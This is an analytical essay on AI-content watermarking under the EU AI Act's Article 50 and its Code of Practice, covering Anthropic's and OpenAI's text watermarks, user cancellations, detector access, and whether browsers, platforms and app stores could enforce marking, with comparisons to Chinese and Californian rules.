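Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act applies to providers, the firms that put an AI system on the EU market, if the system generates audio, images, video or text. The provider must mark the output in a machine-readable format and ensure that others can detect it as artificially generated or manipulated. The marking and detection must also pass four tests, which Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, explain roughly as follows:

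- **Effective:** people can get a detection result and understand what it means.
- **Reliable:** the detector recognises the firm's own content and doesn't flag other content by mistake.
- **Robust:** the mark survives ordinary changes, such as a screenshot or a paraphrase, and holds up against deliberate attacks.
- **Interoperable:** people can detect AI content whichever firm's system made it.

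Each test applies only "as far as this is technically feasible". A provider can also consider the limits of each type of content, the cost and the state of the art. A firm whose text mark disappears after heavy editing may therefore not have broken the law.

Systems that entered the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply at once. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus gave providers of older systems until 2 December. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, estimates that most of the chatbots and image generators people used that summer were older systems.

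The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a firm's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to DesignRush, a marketing trade publication. The 3% limit applies to firms with a turnover above €500 million. A firm that size that expects marking to drive away customers worth 1% of a year's turnover still does better by complying if it thinks its chance of receiving the maximum fine is more than one in three.

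### The Code of Practice

The European Commission had independent experts write a code that turns the four tests into specific measures. Firms can choose whether to sign it, but the duty to mark applies either way. Signatories can rely on the code's measures to demonstrate compliance, while other firms must show that their own methods are adequate. The Commission warns that different national authorities will assess those methods individually. Signatories also agree to give the authorities access to their marking and detection tools on a reasoned request, so a regulator can check for a text watermark that rivals and customers cannot see.

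Bontcheva and colleagues conclude that no single technique can pass all four tests for most content. Images, audio, video, and text in files such as PDFs or Word documents must therefore carry both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Text that people copy and paste can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. A firm may also keep a log of its output, but the log can't replace the marks.

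The watermark is compulsory for free-form text longer than 200 tokens, about 150 words. The law firm Freshfields notes that the final code added this threshold. Short passages contain too little evidence for a reliable result, so the exemption makes technical sense, but it covers a lot of the text that people worry about. A network of fake accounts could post 10,000 comments of 60 tokens each, and the code wouldn't require a firm to mark any of them. In practice, many short texts will carry a mark anyway. A model writes one token at a time and the length of its answer usually can't be known in advance, so the simplest design marks every answer from the start.

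Signatories must offer a free detector, though firms with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use. For most content, the detector must be open to the public if the public may see the content. For free-form text, however, any signatory may restrict its watermark detector to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and schools, because unreliable results could mislead the public. The restriction is supposed to end once better methods exist, but the code sets no date or level of accuracy at which a firm must open its detector.

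The code also sets no minimum detection rate, and firms test their marks against their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. Bontcheva and colleagues expect a mark to withstand ordinary changes such as word substitution, but OpenAI's textGrain rarely survives a change to a quarter of the words. OpenAI can argue that nobody can do much better yet, and a regulator has no agreed minimum to hold it to.

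### Finding the right detector

Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies that run the same open model, such as DeepSeek, and each mark its text with a different key. To check a suspicious post, a reader would have to query a hundred detectors, which would be impractical even though every company had marked its text.

Bontcheva and colleagues give signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, and allow four ways of doing it:

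1. **A common access method.** A single service passes the text to the relevant detectors and interprets their answers.
2. **A signpost.** The content carries a publicly readable sign that shows which detector to use.
3. **A shared detector.** A group of signatories runs one detector for all its members, and any other signatory can join.
4. **Another method** that connects the signatories' detectors about as well.

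These options affect false accusations differently. If a service queries a hundred detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of human text, and their errors are independent, at least one will flag a given human essay about 63% of the time. To bring the combined rate down to 1%, each detector would have to wrongly flag only one human text in 10,000. With the simplified single-round watermark, the average marked passage would then need about 1,380 tokens to be detected, up from about 540.

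A signpost avoids most of this problem because the reader consults only one detector. But anyone who can read a signpost can also check whether an edit has removed it, and perhaps plant a false one. Earlier drafts of the code came closer to requiring signposts. According to Freshfields, the second draft made a publicly readable watermark a separate obligation for audio, images and video, while the final version makes it one of several options.

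### Who signed

By the end of July 2026 about 190 organisations had signed the code. On 18 November the European Commission's list had 266 signatories. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers, 219 had signed the section for organisations that use AI systems and must label certain content, and 56 had signed both.

Signatories to the provider section include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The airline Lufthansa and Barcelona's provincial council also signed, so the number of signatures is a poor guide to how much AI content the code covers. The leading developers that had not signed were xAI, Amazon, Apple, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Midjourney, although Amazon and Apple had joined the White House commitments on marking. Stability AI had not signed either, but Black Forest Labs had. These two companies supplied the models behind many of the image apps that Rijsbosch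 and colleagues audited.

A firm can comply with Article 50 in its own way, so these absences are not violations. But a firm outside the code has no duty to join the February 2027 arrangements, so a reader who tries every connected detector and gets no result still couldn't rule out Grok, xAI's chatbot, as the source.

### Claude's text in August 2026

Anthropic disclosed its text watermark in an update to its help pages, without a product announcement. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg took this as a sign that the company saw the change as compliance and not as a new feature. The watermark came with no visible label, and users could not turn it off. It applied to new Claude models worldwide, including when customers used them through other companies' cloud services.

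In a longer explanation published on 14 August, Anthropic said it was marking text in every country because "we don't yet have a durable way to scope it by region". The company said it would keep evaluating other approaches, so worldwide marking may not be permanent. It also pointed out that other major developers had signed the same code and would add their own watermarks.

By then some customers had already left. 凤凰网's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Business Insider's reporting, says that dozens of people had posted on X since that Monday that they had cancelled Claude partly because of the watermark. Business Insider interviewed four people who said they had cancelled, some of whom provided confirmation. They disliked a lasting mark in their work and worried that clients would notice it, for example in coding projects.

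One of the four, Arturo Villarroya, works in public policy and paid for a plan that starts at $100 a month. He feared that text he had written himself would carry the mark even if Claude had only translated it, checked its spelling or corrected its citations. He thought this could cause trouble in workplaces and universities with strict rules on AI, and said he was moving to the coding tool Cursor and to Grok. Anthropic told Business Insider that it had seen no upward trend in cancellations since the announcement.

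### Objections to the mark

There is only weak evidence for some critics' claim that watermarks make writing worse. Google's trial on Gemini found no significant difference in users' ratings, and Anthropic reports no effect on content, creativity or readability in its own tests. Uuk reports that experts rejected the claim.

A better objection is that the mark affects people it was not meant for. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that the Act exempts text a model has only proofread, but Claude's watermark does not. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to tidy, translate or format a human-written release could end up with an AI signature on it.

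Anthropic replies that light proofreading leaves too few of Claude's words in a text for the mark to be detected. This addresses the complaint about tidying but not the one about translation, because translated text carries the full mark.

Stan also observes that a publisher can run an article written entirely by AI without any label. Publishers are responsible for visible labels, but only on text that informs the public on matters of public interest. They don't need a label if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. The article would still contain the hidden mark, but few readers could check for it. A student's translated essay carries the same mark, and the student's school can apply for a detector. An honest student may therefore be more likely to face questions than the publisher.

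Masnick (2026), who writes for the technology site Techdirt, makes a broader version of this argument: the Act addresses a threat that never really materialised, and its costs will fall mostly on people who use AI properly. Someone who wants to deceive can paraphrase the text until the mark is gone. CREATe, a university research centre on copyright, adds that even when nobody tries to cheat, checks for marks like Claude's will flag some text they shouldn't and miss some they should catch. These are reasons to treat a detection result as a reason to investigate, not as proof of misconduct. They are arguments against marking itself only if schools and employers can't be trusted to do that.

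People raised several separate worries about privacy:

- **Identity.** Some feared that the mark could identify them. Anthropic denies this, though outsiders can't confirm it.
- **The detector.** Checking a passage may mean uploading a private letter or an unpublished manuscript to an AI company. Under the code, signatories must delete the text as soon as the check is done and may not use it for anything else, apart from narrow exceptions such as preventing abuse.
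- **Disclosure.** Some users simply didn't want anyone to know that they had used AI. Gizmodo reports that some who cancelled admitted they didn't want clients or teachers to recognise work that they expected a human to do. Anthropic has no reply that would satisfy these customers, because showing that AI helped to write a text is the purpose of the law.

### OpenAI's narrower rollout

In August OpenAI was still working to extend its marks to text. On 5 October it announced textGrain, a watermark for text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, for users in the EU only. API customers anywhere in the world could turn the mark on immediately, while the EU rollout was to follow within weeks, Rijo reports. OpenAI called text watermarking and detection early technologies with significant limitations and said it would take a phased approach. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT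 and Codex* (2026) quotes The Verge as calling the mark EU-only "at first", but OpenAI hasn't committed to a date for ChatGPT and Codex users elsewhere.

OpenAI had found a way to limit marking by region within about two months of Anthropic saying it had none. Their products may explain part of the difference. OpenAI can estimate where a ChatGPT user is from their account or connection. Anthropic puts its watermark into the model itself, and many people reach Claude through other companies' software, so Anthropic may not know which country the reader or even the user is in. OpenAI avoids that difficulty by leaving the choice to its API customers. Anthropic could have done the same, so technical constraints are only part of the explanation. Anthropic may also have judged that a mark isn't very useful if it disappears when someone connects from another country.

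OpenAI's approach also leaves some of the work of complying to other firms. If a Spanish company builds a letter-writing app on OpenAI's API, it is the provider of that app and must ensure that the text carries a mark. To do so, it has to know that the mark is off by default. The code encourages, but does not require, firms that supply models to build in marking so that their customers don't have to arrange it.

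### What carried a mark on 2 December

The day before the transition period ended, Jonniaux (2026) told French readers in *AI Act* that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude would have to sign everything they produced. This overstated the rule, since short text is exempt and computer code allows few free choices. The article also omitted several other large developers whose position is harder to establish.

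| Firm | Signed the provider section | Text | Images and other media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | Marks Gemini's text, since 2024 | SynthID on images, audio and video |
| Anthropic | Yes | Marks Claude's text worldwide | Content Credentials on supported files |
| OpenAI | Yes | Announced marks for ChatGPT and Codex in the EU; optional in the API | Content Credentials and SynthID on images; SynthID on audio |
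| Meta | Yes | Unclear | Label, watermark and metadata on photorealistic images |
| Microsoft | Yes | Unclear | Content Credentials on Bing's images in the 2025 audit |
| Mistral | Yes | Unclear | Content Credentials on Le Chat's images in the 2025 audit |
| xAI | No | Unclear | Metadata found in early 2025, but no mark found that November |

"Unclear" means the public record doesn't settle the question. Meta, Microsoft and Mistral committed to marking text when they signed, and a firm can add an invisible watermark without announcing it. Outsiders can't easily check, for the same reason Desyatirikov struggled to confirm the mark on Claude.

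Anthropic's record is the most detailed. By early December, its help pages listed watermark support for 19 Claude models, including several released long before the deadline. Text from six of the older models may not reliably carry the mark if a developer changes the settings that control how the model picks its words. Google had the least left to do for text, but more kinds of content to cover. United Nations University notes that Gemini, unlike Claude, also produces audio and video.

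### Did marking cost Anthropic customers?

In the four-firm dilemma, a firm that marks its text while its rivals don't loses customers to them. Claude's case in August 2026 came closer to this than any earlier one outsiders could observe. Google had marked Gemini's text for two years, but this attracted little attention, and many users probably never knew.

The public complaints show that some users will leave over a watermark, but not how many. Dozens of posts are very few for a company that already had 300,000 business customers in September 2025. Some people who write on X that they have cancelled have not, and those who stay rarely post about it.

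Anthropic's statement that cancellations weren't rising is more informative, though it comes from an interested party and covers only the first few days. Suppose, for illustration, that Claude had a million subscribers and 4% of them cancelled in an ordinary month, which is about 5,300 in four days. If the watermark had driven away an extra hundred, the total would have risen by 2% and nobody would have noticed. If it had driven away 1% of subscribers, there would have been 10,000 extra cancellations, and the total would have almost tripled. The statement, if true, is strong evidence that subscribers didn't leave quickly in large numbers, but weak evidence against a small or slow loss.

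A count of cancellations can miss a fall in use. A business that pays by the token can move half of its work to another model without cancelling anything, and a subscriber may stay until the end of a billing period. OpenAI's 2023 survey, by contrast, asked people whether they would use ChatGPT less. Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* found no evidence of material losses for Anthropic, but no published usage or revenue figures isolate the effect of the watermark.

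Even detailed figures would be hard to interpret because Claude's customers had many other reasons to leave:

- In April, Fortune (2026) reported that several power users had said they were cancelling over poor performance in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic had also tested removing the tool from its $20 plan for about 2% of new sign-ups.
- In May, Anthropic put subscribers' use of outside agent tools behind a separate credit meter, and OpenAI tried to win over the users who objected, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026).
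- In August, some of the people who said they had cancelled also cited a newspaper article about the past business practices of the chief executive's wife, Gizmodo notes.
- In September, InternetUA's *Claude втрачає платних користувачів* (2026) listed the hidden mark alongside usage limits, the curbs on outside agents, a weak voice mode and the lack of image, video and music generation.

The April and May complaints came before the watermark, so much of the discontent had nothing to do with it. The watermark may still have prompted people who were already annoyed to leave. If so, a firm with happier customers would lose fewer of them by marking its text.

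August was also a mild test of the penalty, because almost nobody could read the mark. The users who left were reacting to the idea of the mark or to what might happen later, and a wider release of the detector could cause a second, larger wave of departures. Some customers may have stayed because they knew rivals would soon mark their text too, so switching would get them only a few more months of unmarked text.

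OpenAI decided to mark text by default only where the law also binds its rivals. This is probably better evidence than the cancellations, though doubt about the mark's value would also explain the decision.

The two rollouts have also created a natural experiment. Claude and ChatGPT should both mark their text in the EU by now, but users elsewhere can still switch from Claude to ChatGPT to get unmarked text. If the first-mover penalty is large, Claude should have lost usage share to ChatGPT outside the EU since August, and lost more there than it did in the EU after ChatGPT began marking. Anyone with usage figures by country could check this, including the firms themselves and any regulator that asks them for the data.

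### California and China

Two other governments have required developers to mark AI content. China's labelling rules, which took effect in September 2025, require a label that people can see or hear and, for files, a hidden label in the metadata as well. California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as the European requirement, and covers providers with at least a million monthly users. It applies to images, video and audio, so it doesn't require OpenAI to mark ChatGPT's text.

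| | China | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date | September 2025 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December for older ones |
| Text | Visible label | Not covered | Hidden mark |
| How people check | They read or hear the label | Free public detector | Public detector, but firms may restrict the one for text |

The Chinese and European rules for text have opposite weaknesses. A reader of a Chinese chatbot's answer sees at once that AI wrote it, but anyone who passes the answer on can easily delete the label. A European text watermark survives copying and some editing, but the person who receives the text usually can't read the watermark. According to 凤凰网, some Claude users who were unhappy with the watermark considered moving to Chinese models.

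The best measurement of compliance comes from a test in August 2026 by Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, and the human rights group WITNESS. They examined thirteen companies whose traffic appeared to put them above California's threshold, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Midjourney, Mistral and TikTok, as well as Grok. Seven did not seem to have a public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every image made with the company's own tool.

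These results are poor, given that the companies had known about the laws for a long time and that recognising their own unaltered images should be the easy part. The failures are more serious under California's law, which already applied to these companies in full, than under the EU's, which gave most existing products until December. Indicator says the seven companies without a detector seemed to be breaking current legal obligations. However, the test came within weeks of the starting date, and a repeat in early 2027 would show whether the companies were late or had decided to ignore the rule.

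Nobody seems to have tested Chinese providers in the same way.

### Compliance that protects nobody

A provider can meet most of these rules and still give the public little protection, just as a domain owner can publish a DMARC record but set it to "none". In one version of this, which Ball calls "Machine-Only Transparency", a person who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark, although the Act requires that people get clear information by the time they first encounter the content.

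Even readers who want to check text for a mark usually can't. Scott Aaronson, whose 2022 proposal led to the kind of watermark Claude uses, told EUobserver that he was "gratified" to see the law pass but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools (Byrne 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*). Anthropic said in August that it would soon offer a way to check text for Claude's mark, but in early December that service was still in private preview.

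Restricting access to a detector doesn't always make adoption shallow. If a newspaper can check a suspicious letter before printing it, its readers benefit without having access themselves. But the people who would act on a result need to get it in time, which depends on how quickly firms approve requests from schools and newsrooms and how many detectors each school or newsroom has to apply for. Firms could publish their approval times and the number of checks they run, so that outsiders could judge whether anyone uses the marks.

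Marking is off by default in OpenAI's API, which is a clearer case. If few of the European companies that build on the API turn it on, much of the text the law covers will be unmarked, whatever ChatGPT does. The image audit gives some reason to expect this, since only eleven of the forty products not made by the model's own developer had hidden marks. A regulator could easily find out by asking OpenAI what share of the text its API produces for European customers is marked.

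## Browsers, platforms and app stores as gatekeepers for AI content

European law now requires AI firms to mark what their products generate, but a mark protects people only if someone checks for it. A few large companies took over the checking for web encryption and email. Chrome checks for a certificate whenever it opens a site, and Gmail tests every incoming message, so most users never have to do it themselves. Companies that run browsers, platforms and app stores could do the same for AI content.

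### What gave browsers and mailbox providers their power

Four things let browser makers and mailbox providers push others into adopting a feature:

1. They stood between nearly all senders and nearly all users. A newsletter that Gmail rejected lost every subscriber who used Gmail.
2. Their software could check for the feature every time, without help from the user.
3. They could penalise its absence, with a "Not secure" label or a rejected message, and an honest sender could escape the penalty by adopting the feature.
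4. They gained from doing so, because safer browsing and less spam made their own products better.

The table applies these conditions to the companies that could act as gatekeepers for AI content.

| Candidate | Stands between AI content and its audience | Can check automatically | Can penalise a missing mark | Gains from doing so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsers and search engines | For content on the open web | In principle for pictures, not for text | No | A little |
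| Social platforms | For public pictures and videos | Yes, if the mark survives | No | Unclear, since labels may reduce engagement |
| App stores | For phone apps, not websites | Partly, by testing the app | Yes, by refusing the app | Probably loses revenue |
| Cloud marketplaces | For many business customers | Partly, by testing the model | Yes, by refusing the model | Probably loses revenue |
| Model-hosting sites | For many downloadable models | Partly, by testing the model | Yes, by refusing the model | Very little |

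No candidate gatekeeper meets all four conditions. Browsers, search engines and social platforms handle content, but they can't penalise it for lacking an AI mark because a person may have made it. App stores, cloud marketplaces and hosting sites handle AI products, so they could reject those that don't mark their output, but they have little reason to.

### Checks in Chrome and Search

In May 2026 Google added a check for its SynthID watermark to Search and said Chrome would get one within weeks, according to Search Engine Journal. People can select a picture with Google's visual search tools and ask whether AI made it. The Gemini app had offered such checks since November 2025. In *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, published that month, Google promised to extend them to Content Credentials from other firms' products, and it began to do so in May 2026.

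These checks run only when someone asks for them. People have run 50 million since the Gemini launch, according to 9to5Google's *Google is adding AI detection for photos, videos, and audio to Search*. Google had by then marked more than 100 billion images and videos, as Tarre (2026) reports in *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*. That is at most one check for every 2,000 marked items. Someone who shares a fake photograph of a flood usually believes it is real, so they have no reason to check it. Chrome checks the certificate of every site people open, so it protects even those who suspect nothing.

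Automatic checks are also harder for pictures than for sites. Chrome verifies a certificate on the user's own device, and it could verify a Content Credential in the same way. Anthropic's public tool *Check if a file was made with Claude* already works this way, running in the visitor's browser without uploading the file. But a screenshot removes a credential. SynthID watermarks are more durable, but if every copy of Chrome contained the detector, forgers could test their edits against it until the mark disappeared. If Google kept the detector on its own servers instead, Chrome would have to send it every picture a person viewed, and many people would object.

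A search engine has an easier job because it already holds copies of the images it lists. According to *AI Watermarking*, Google has said it will use Content Credentials to show which images in its search results are AI-generated. People would then see this information without having to ask for it.

OpenAI's public checker covers only OpenAI's own images and audio, and Anthropic's covers only Claude's credentials on files. Neither checks text. OpenAI also lets other companies' software run its check through an API, so a social platform could check every upload automatically.

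Google has reduced the number of different marks by sharing SynthID. Nvidia adopted it in 2025, and OpenAI, the Korean internet company Kakao and the voice generator ElevenLabs followed in 2026, according to *Google is Bringing SynthID and C2PA Verification to Search and Chrome* (Sha, 2026). *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) also lists Apple. If those firms let Google's tools read their marks, one check in Chrome could eventually cover a large share of AI pictures. Text is further behind because each firm uses its own key.

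### What social platforms label

Social platforms can check content more easily than browsers can, because every post passes through their servers before anyone sees it. Between April and June 2025, just over two-thirds of 40 popular platforms had policies that explicitly addressed AI content, according to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube all let creators label their own posts as AI-generated and also added labels automatically. Instagram, TikTok and YouTube require creators to disclose realistic AI content, although Instagram's rule excludes still images, and X has no disclosure requirement.

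Some of the labels are easy to miss because they appeared only in the post's description, which takes a click or two to open. This was true of 40% of the labels on Instagram and 18% on YouTube.

Journalists and researchers have tested the automatic labels by posting AI files and checking whether the labels appeared. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a test using one video from OpenAI's Sora that carried a Content Credential. Indicator, the publication that later tested firms' detectors under California's law, ran two larger audits. Rijsbosch and colleagues ran one in September 2026.

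| Test | What the testers posted | Posts with a label |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | 1 video on 8 platforms | 1 of 8 (YouTube, in the description) |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on 5 platforms | 169 (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Over 200 images and videos on 5 platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 15 of 105 |
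| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files from 10 AI tools on 4 platforms, 59 uploads in all | 36 (61%): Instagram 82%, YouTube 63%, TikTok 59%, X 41% |

The tests used different files, so small differences in their results mean little, but Instagram's improvement looks real. Indicator made its March files with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. In September, Instagram labelled all five test files from those companies. Instagram may have changed its software, or the companies may have changed their marks, as OpenAI did in May.

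Fifteen of the 17 files in the September test carried a mark that standard tools could read, so the platforms missed many readable marks. One reason is that they read only some formats. Meta's image tool records that a picture is AI-generated in a metadata field designed by the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. In the March audit, Instagram recognised some of these pictures, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Pinterest recognised OpenAI's Content Credentials but not Google's, although both firms use the same standard. This resembles the coordination problem in Example B more than the dilemma in Example A, because no platform loses users to a rival by reading one more metadata field.

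Marks can also disappear before content reaches viewers. Indicator found that saving a video to a laptop before posting it elsewhere could remove the metadata. Platforms also strip marks. All eight platforms in the Washington Post's test removed Sora's credential, so viewers could not have checked the video themselves. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts again in 2026, most of the original metadata was gone. The marks that Google's and OpenAI's checkers detect had survived, presumably because SynthID is embedded in the picture itself. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own label into the downloaded file, where the next platform could read it.

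A platform may also read a mark without showing the result to users. Andy Parsons, who works on Content Credentials at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally.

Fresh, unaltered files are easier to label than ordinary posts, so Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 ordinary posts in August 2026, using search terms such as "flood", "war" and "trump", plus a few about AI. They examined 500 closely and found 43 deepfakes, meaning generated or manipulated content that could pass as real, among the 400 that came from the non-AI search terms. Only 14 of the 43 (33%) carried a platform's label. With so few posts, the true rate could plausibly be between about 20% and 47%, but the shortfall matters because the median deepfake in the sample had 160,000 views. The researchers counted a post as AI only when they saw clear signs, so they probably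 missed the most convincing fakes.

### Why a missing mark can't be penalised like a missing certificate

Chrome could treat a missing certificate as a fault because every honest website can get one. A shop labelled "Not secure" could remove the label by installing a certificate. Browsers can't treat a missing AI mark the same way, because a genuine photograph has no reason to carry one and the photographer has nothing to install that would remove a warning.

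Suppose people post 1,000 pictures, 300 of them AI-generated, and the platform finds a mark on 60% of those 300. It labels those 180 pictures, leaving 820, of which 700 are human work. If the platform demoted every unmarked picture, about six in seven of the demotions would wrongly penalise human work. Better marking would make the policy even less fair, because that share would rise to 98% if the platform found marks on 95% of the AI pictures.

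Platforms can label posts that carry a mark, but this tends to discourage adoption. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research in which people engaged less with posts that carried an AI label, which gives an advertiser who wants views a reason to choose a generator that leaves no mark. The AI label puts people who use marked tools at a disadvantage, whereas Chrome's label did this to sites that had not adopted encryption. A platform that became very good at reading marks could therefore increase the first-mover penalty for the firms that add them.

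Labels can also mislead people about unlabelled content. *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis of a California bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, includes a warning from the bill's author that visible labels imply unlabelled content is authentic. If platforms label a third of deepfakes, the rest may look more believable than they would with no labels at all.

One way around the problem is to mark genuine content as well. From 2028, California will require new cameras and phones to record by default which device took a picture and when. If nearly every real photograph carried such a record, a picture without one would deserve some suspicion. That is a long way off, because old photographs, scans and screenshots will have no record, and platforms that strip metadata would strip this too. Forgers can also make a real photograph look fake by passing it through an AI tool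 that returns it unchanged except for a watermark, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2713* (2026) describes.

Text has no equivalent of a camera, because no device can verify that a person composed an essay rather than retyping it from a chatbot.

### Penalising the product instead

A gatekeeper that can't judge an unmarked picture may still judge the app that made it. An app store reviewer knows that an image generator's pictures are AI-made, and can request ten and run them through the public checkers. If none has a mark, the app doesn't mark its output. The developer can escape the penalty by adding marks, just as a website could by installing a certificate. I think this answers the objection about human work, though it moves the difficulty elsewhere.

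App stores have not used this power much outside China. Most of the image generators in the 2025 audit, which drew partly on Apple's App Store, did not mark their pictures. Article 7 of China's 2025 labelling measures requires a store to ask whether an app generates content with AI and, if so, to check its labelling documents before listing it.

An app store has limited power to make AI developers mark their output, because people can also open ChatGPT or Grok in a browser. A developer could mark its output during the review and stop afterwards, though the store could repeat the test. Text is harder to test because the reviewer would need each developer's detector. A store also earns money from the apps it lists, and refusing a popular chatbot would annoy its customers. Browser makers faced a similar risk when they considered stricter warnings for unencrypted sites, and they waited until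 few such sites were left.

From 1 January 2027, sites where developers share AI models for anyone to download may not knowingly offer a system that fails to add the marks required by *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025). On 30 September 2026, California also dropped the Act's threshold of a million monthly users for AI developers, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains. Small developers therefore have to mark their output too, which probably widens the range of models that hosting sites must refuse.

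The rule could still produce shallow adoption. A site could reasonably argue that a downloadable model adds marks as supplied, even if users can easily delete the watermarking step. Because the rule covers only sites that act "knowingly", a site has little reason to test the models it hosts. People can also download the same model from a site outside California's reach.

Cloud marketplaces, which rent out access to many firms' models, appear to fall outside the hosting rule because it covers only sites that offer a model's code or files for download. California regulates rented models through the developer instead. A developer that learns a licensee has altered the licensed system so that it no longer complies has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. A notified licensee has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and if it does neither, the developer must report it to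 the state's attorney general. But developers have no duty to look for violations, so those that don't look will rarely have to act. A marketplace could go further by making marking a condition of sale, though it would risk losing developers and customers to a less demanding competitor.

### Gatekeepers that also sell AI

Google makes Chrome, Search, YouTube and Gemini. Meta owns Instagram and has its own image generator, and TikTok and X also have AI tools. Each company could favour its own products when it decides what to label.

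Audits give mixed evidence on whether platforms favour their own companies' AI tools when labelling content. In October 2025 Indicator found that Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own tools. By September 2026 the platforms had become much better at recognising such content. In Rijsbosch and colleagues' test, the four platforms labelled all six uploads from their own company's tool, but only 30 of the other 53 (57%). X labelled Grok's files but missed those from Meta, Adobe and CapCut (TikTok's editing tool). TikTok labelled CapCut's files but missed OpenAI's.

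If labels reduce engagement, a platform hurts its own customers when it labels AI videos made with its own tools but not those made with a rival's. The most likely explanation is therefore that a company finds its own marks easiest to read. Viewers who see labels on one company's AI videos may still mistake a rival's unlabeled ones for real footage.

Google has a commercial reason to tell people that a picture is AI-made only when they ask, whatever its other reasons. When Chrome began to label unencrypted pages in 2017, Gmail had used encryption by default for seven years, so the label fell mostly on other companies' sites. An automatic notice on AI pictures would fall heavily on Google's own customers, because Google marks its pictures, while those from generators that add no mark would get no notice. Google's public objection, made by Massin, is that a flood of overlapping labels would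 make it harder for people to get the context they need.

Sharing SynthID also gives Google influence over its competitors. If OpenAI, Apple and Nvidia all depend on a watermark Google developed, Google's decisions about who may use the detector affect all of them. Content Credentials avoid this problem because no single company controls the standard, so firms have good reason to keep using both.

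### Duties on platforms in China and California

China has required platforms to review and label AI content since September 2025. Gao and colleagues describe it as the only country with nationwide rules covering the distribution of all kinds of AI content. A platform must label a post as AI-generated if the file's metadata records that it is, as possibly AI-generated if only the uploader declares it, and as suspected if the platform finds other traces. The third label lets platforms flag posts that have neither metadata nor a declaration, which may catch more fakes but will also label some human work as suspected AI content.

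The EU relies on platforms more loosely. Its Digital Services Act lists prominent labels on deepfakes among the measures that platforms with more than 45 million EU users can take against serious risks to society. Rijsbosch and colleagues read this as a clear expectation but not a direct obligation.

California's duties begin on 1 January 2027 and apply to social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users, but not to browsers or app stores. Each platform must look for marks that follow widely adopted standards, show users which AI system or camera produced the content, and let them inspect the details. It must not knowingly strip these marks, to the extent technically feasible. If platforms obey, the ban on stripping alone would change the result of the Washington Post's test.

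The Act covers only marks that follow specifications from an established standards body. Content Credentials do, but Google's SynthID, the mark that survived uploading in the September test, may not. A platform might therefore comply while ignoring the more durable mark. The September 2026 amendments address this gap by requiring developers' marks to follow recognised industry standards or work with them.

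The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day a platform breaks the law counts as a separate violation. If courts counted only days, a platform that ignored the Act for a year would owe about $1.8 million, a negligible amount for a company of Meta's size. If they counted every stripped file, the penalty for 10,000 files would be $50 million, and Instagram handles far more files than that.
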